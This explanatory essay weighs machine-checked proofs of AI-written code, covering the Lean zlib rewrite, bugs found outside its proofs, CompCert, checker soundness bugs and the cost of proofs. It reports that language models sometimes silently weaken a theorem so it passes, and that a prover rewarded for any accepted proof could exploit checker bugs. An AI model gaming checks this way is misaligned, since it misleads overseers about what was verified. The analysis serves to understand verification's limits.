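Suppose that a proof consists of 1,000 smaller results, and that a generator proves each one correctly in half of its attempts. If it wrote all 1,000 in one go, with nothing to check them, the chance that every one was right would be 0.5^1000, which is practically zero. With a checker, it can retry each result until one attempt passes. That takes two attempts on average, or about 2,000 in all. In general, K results with a success rate of a need about

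K / a

attempts. A proof twice as long needs twice as many attempts, but the finished version contains no more invalid steps than the short one, namely none. The generator's mistakes cost time and money and don't stay in the program.

If a model leaves the century rule out of every attempt at a leap-year function, a vote among the attempts still selects one of them, while a proof checker with the right specification rejects them all. The retries then achieve nothing, but the failure is visible because no proof was accepted.

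### What the zlib proof covers

De Moura's main example of what AI can do here is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Claude rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance, ran the library's existing tests, and proved several theorems about the new version. The most important one is, in simplified form,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, about a gigabyte. De Moura explains that the size limit is an accident of how the AI built its proof. In the version that Lean (2026) presented in June, whoever calls the function sets a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it.

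The theorem covers an enormous number of inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is any smaller. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the equation if the decompressor did the same. Two functions that implemented the zlib format incorrectly in the same way could also undo each other while producing files that no other program can open. The project's tests and other theorems address some of these gaps. The theorem also applies only to data that the compressor produced, so it doesn't cover damaged files or files that an attacker wrote by hand, and it places no limit on time or memory.

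The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the new library. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the code wouldn't look verified, then gave it to a Claude agent with several bug-finding tools. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. They found no memory errors in the application's own code but exposed two defects outside the proofs.

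- The part of the library that reads ZIP archives had no theorems at all. It trusted the size stated in a file's header, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
- The Lean runtime, which is C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, added 24 to a requested size without checking for overflow. For a size close to 2^64, the sum wrapped round to about 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of the space it had reserved. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in Bloch's binary search.

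The clean result for the application code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory misuse, and Lean already prevents most memory misuse, even without a theorem about compression.

### Unverified code around the proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program requires. John Regehr's group tested it with Csmith, which later exposed defects in the compiler written by Anthropic's agents. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers the group tested. The bugs that made CompCert mistranslate programs were in its front end, which the proof did not cover. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no such bugs in the verified middle part, although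 other compilers had many there.

In one problem closer to the proof, CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the mathematical model of the processor didn't include that limit. The proof was valid, but for a model that differed slightly from the real processor.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate work across several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. Some of the bugs could crash servers or give users wrong results, so the proofs had eliminated one kind of defect but had not made the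 complete systems reliable.

De Moura claims that verified components fit together correctly by construction. That holds if both components are proved to meet the same specification, but most verified programs today have to work with unverified code.

### Specifications, compilers and checkers

A proof can also be valid but establish the wrong thing. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Computer Things notes that most proof systems also let a programmer assume a statement temporarily, and somebody may forget to replace the assumption with a proof. A tool can list such assumptions, but only someone who knows what the program is for can tell whether a theorem is too weak.

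Errors can also enter through the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function in Lean that extracts part of a text. By the function's logical definition, a request for one byte at an astronomically distant position returns nothing, but the compiled version returned the entire text. The company derived a contradiction from the two answers, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. This works only with an optional feature that accepts the results of compiled code as steps in a proof, and Lean lists that extra assumption on request. But people normally run the compiled version of a verified program, so such a mismatch can also cause failures that the proof appears to rule out.

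Verified compilers such as CompCert reduce this risk, but the hardware can still be a source of it. In Spectre, components that were each correct combined to leak secrets, so a separate proof about each component could have missed the flaw.

The proof checker can be wrong too. Lean (2026) announced on 22 July that Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had found a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the unsolved Collatz conjecture that exploited a different bug. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report on 28 July.

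Lean's release notes for 10 August list five fixes for bugs that could let a false proof through, including those two, and more fixes followed on 21 August. Several people have written their own versions of the kernel as a safeguard. Hindustan Times reasons that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, which is probably true of most bugs. But Lean's notes for 21 August mention a false proof that nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, had also accepted. And in July, according to Lean, Kumar showed that one false proof can exploit two unrelated bugs, one in each checker.

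These bugs mostly need input constructed to exploit them, and Computer Things describes bugs in provers as far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. An AI system is unlikely to trigger one through an ordinary mistake. A system that tries millions of proofs and stops at the first one that passes has more chances to trigger one, especially if its training rewards any accepted proof. After a bug is fixed, though, people can run the corrected checker on all their old proofs, which takes computing time but no new reasoning.

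### What proofs cost

The main reason programmers don't prove their code correct is the work it takes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core that controls the rest of the system). It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At the same rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

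AI systems have greatly reduced the work that at least some proofs require. The figures below come from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

| What the proof covers | Who wrote it | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4 | People | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| One stage of CertiRocq, another verified compiler | Claude Opus 4.6, with human guidance | 7,800 | About 96 hours |
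| About 50 textbook algorithms and data structures | Language models, used by a Microsoft team | Over 100,000 | Weeks |

The essay's author had previously spent several months writing a proof comparable to the CertiRocq one. This time the author wrote no proof code, but chose what to prove next and explained the underlying reasoning when Claude got stuck. Claude also had a published proof of a similar stage to adapt, so proving an unfamiliar program correct would probably take longer.

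Inc. Russia reports an even larger saving. An AI tool built by the researcher Chuyue Sun and her colleagues verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. The same task had previously taken three specialists five months.

Tegmark reported in November 2025 that when people supplied only the specification, AI wrote both the code and the proof without further help on 82 percent of benchmark tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. When people also supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

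Models have since become better at formal proof. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports Mistral's claim that its free model solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. This result is about mathematics, so it can't replace Tegmark's figures for programming. Mistral also says the model found five previously unknown bugs in a separate trial on 57 open-source projects.

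A 27 percent success rate would be very bad for ordinary code, because the other 73 percent of the programs might look finished. Here those programs have no accepted proof, so people can tell them apart from the verified ones.

### The dispute over proof

Kleppmann argues for proof on economic grounds. For most software, he says, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, but AI is changing this by making proofs cheaper and producing more code than people want to review. De Moura adds that a generator can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, whereas a proof covers every input. Tegmark, who goes furthest, wants people to use the most powerful AI systems to discover algorithms, have those systems write the algorithms as verified programs, and then run the programs instead of the AI.

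All three accept that somebody has to write the specification. Kleppmann expects this to become the difficult part, though still much quicker than writing a proof by hand. De Moura suggests that programmers write a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then have the AI write a fast one and prove that the two always agree. He also says that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions. When researchers verified Rabia, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record, they found an inconsistency in an earlier verification that two separate tools had missed.

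How much this helps depends on the program. A sorting function may use an intricate method, but its specification is short and requires only that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. The leap-year specification is as long as the code and repeats the same rule. Someone who doesn't know the century rule will leave it out of both, and the checker will accept a proof that the defective function is correct. Payroll rules and tax tables are much more like the leap-year function than like sorting.

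June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that programmers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications too, according to Inc. Russia. In the same article, Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis sells software testing, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further defects with its own tests. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his account agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

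Programs that act on the physical world raise a harder problem. Tegmark's example is an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. A proof could show that the program gives the right commands for a mathematical model of the rocket, but not that the model describes the actual engines and sensors. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have also proposed that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Critics reply that such a proof would require a precise account of which sequences harm people, and that nobody can predict the effects of a new virus on a human body well enough to write that account.

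Omohundro answers that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter, that engineers already use formal models with safety margins, and that people can design machines to be provably safe. This is persuasive for a simple mechanism, such as an interlock that keeps two motors from running at once. It is much less persuasive for the virus, because knowing the laws of physics doesn't make it practical to calculate what they imply for a whole body. But the objection is to guarantees about the world, while the argument about code generators concerns defects relative to a specification, which a proof can rule out, as its supporters claim.

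### The chance that a program has no defects

With a fixed error rate per line, a program's chance of having no defects falls towards zero as it gets longer. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby instead consider the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a defect, however long it runs. An engineer who knows how the program was designed and verified could put this probability at, say, 90 percent, and it need not fall with every added line.

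Suppose an engineer is 95 percent sure that a specification is right, and 99 percent sure that no fault in the checker, compiler or hardware invalidates the proof. If these doubts are independent, the program has a 94 percent chance of being perfect, whether it has a thousand lines or a million. Without a proof or any other checks, a million lines from the 99.99 percent generator would have practically no chance of being perfect.

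Larger programs usually need longer specifications, however, and the same multiplication of probabilities can then apply to the specification. If each statement has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a specification of 2,000 statements has an 82 percent chance of being entirely right, and one of 100,000 statements has a 0.005 percent chance. A proof therefore helps most when the specification is much shorter than the code.

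A real chance of perfection also changes what to expect from a long period of use. If π is the probability that a program is perfect, and an imperfect version would fail on each run with probability f, the chance of n runs without a failure is

π + (1 − π)(1 − f)^n

This never falls below π, however large n becomes. After 1,000 hours without a failure, someone who started with good reason to put π at 50 percent should give the program a better than even chance of running another 9,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini calculated a 10 percent chance for someone who started with no opinion.

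Clean runs can raise π, but only if an imperfect program would probably have failed by then. If π starts at 50 percent, 5,000 clean runs raise it to more than 99 percent when f is one in 1,000, but leave it at almost exactly 50 percent when f is one in a billion. Most of the evidence for a high π must therefore come from the design and the proof.

Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea to safety systems with two parts, such as a complicated main system for shutting down a reactor and a simple backup. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and the backup has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. Both can fail on the same demand only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect, so the chance of that is at most

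0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take three million clean tests, compared with 30,000 for the main system's one in 10,000. After Knight and Leveson's experiment, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two programs. Here they can multiply, because whether the backup is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. They do have to know the two numbers, or at least be unsure of them for unrelated reasons. If both parts rest on the same mistaken description of the reactor, the real risk could be much higher.

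The hardest part is justifying a value for π. CompCert's verified middle part is good evidence that π can be high for code covered by a proof. Fonseca and colleagues found defects in all three systems they examined, which suggests that π is much lower for a complete product in which only the core has a proof.
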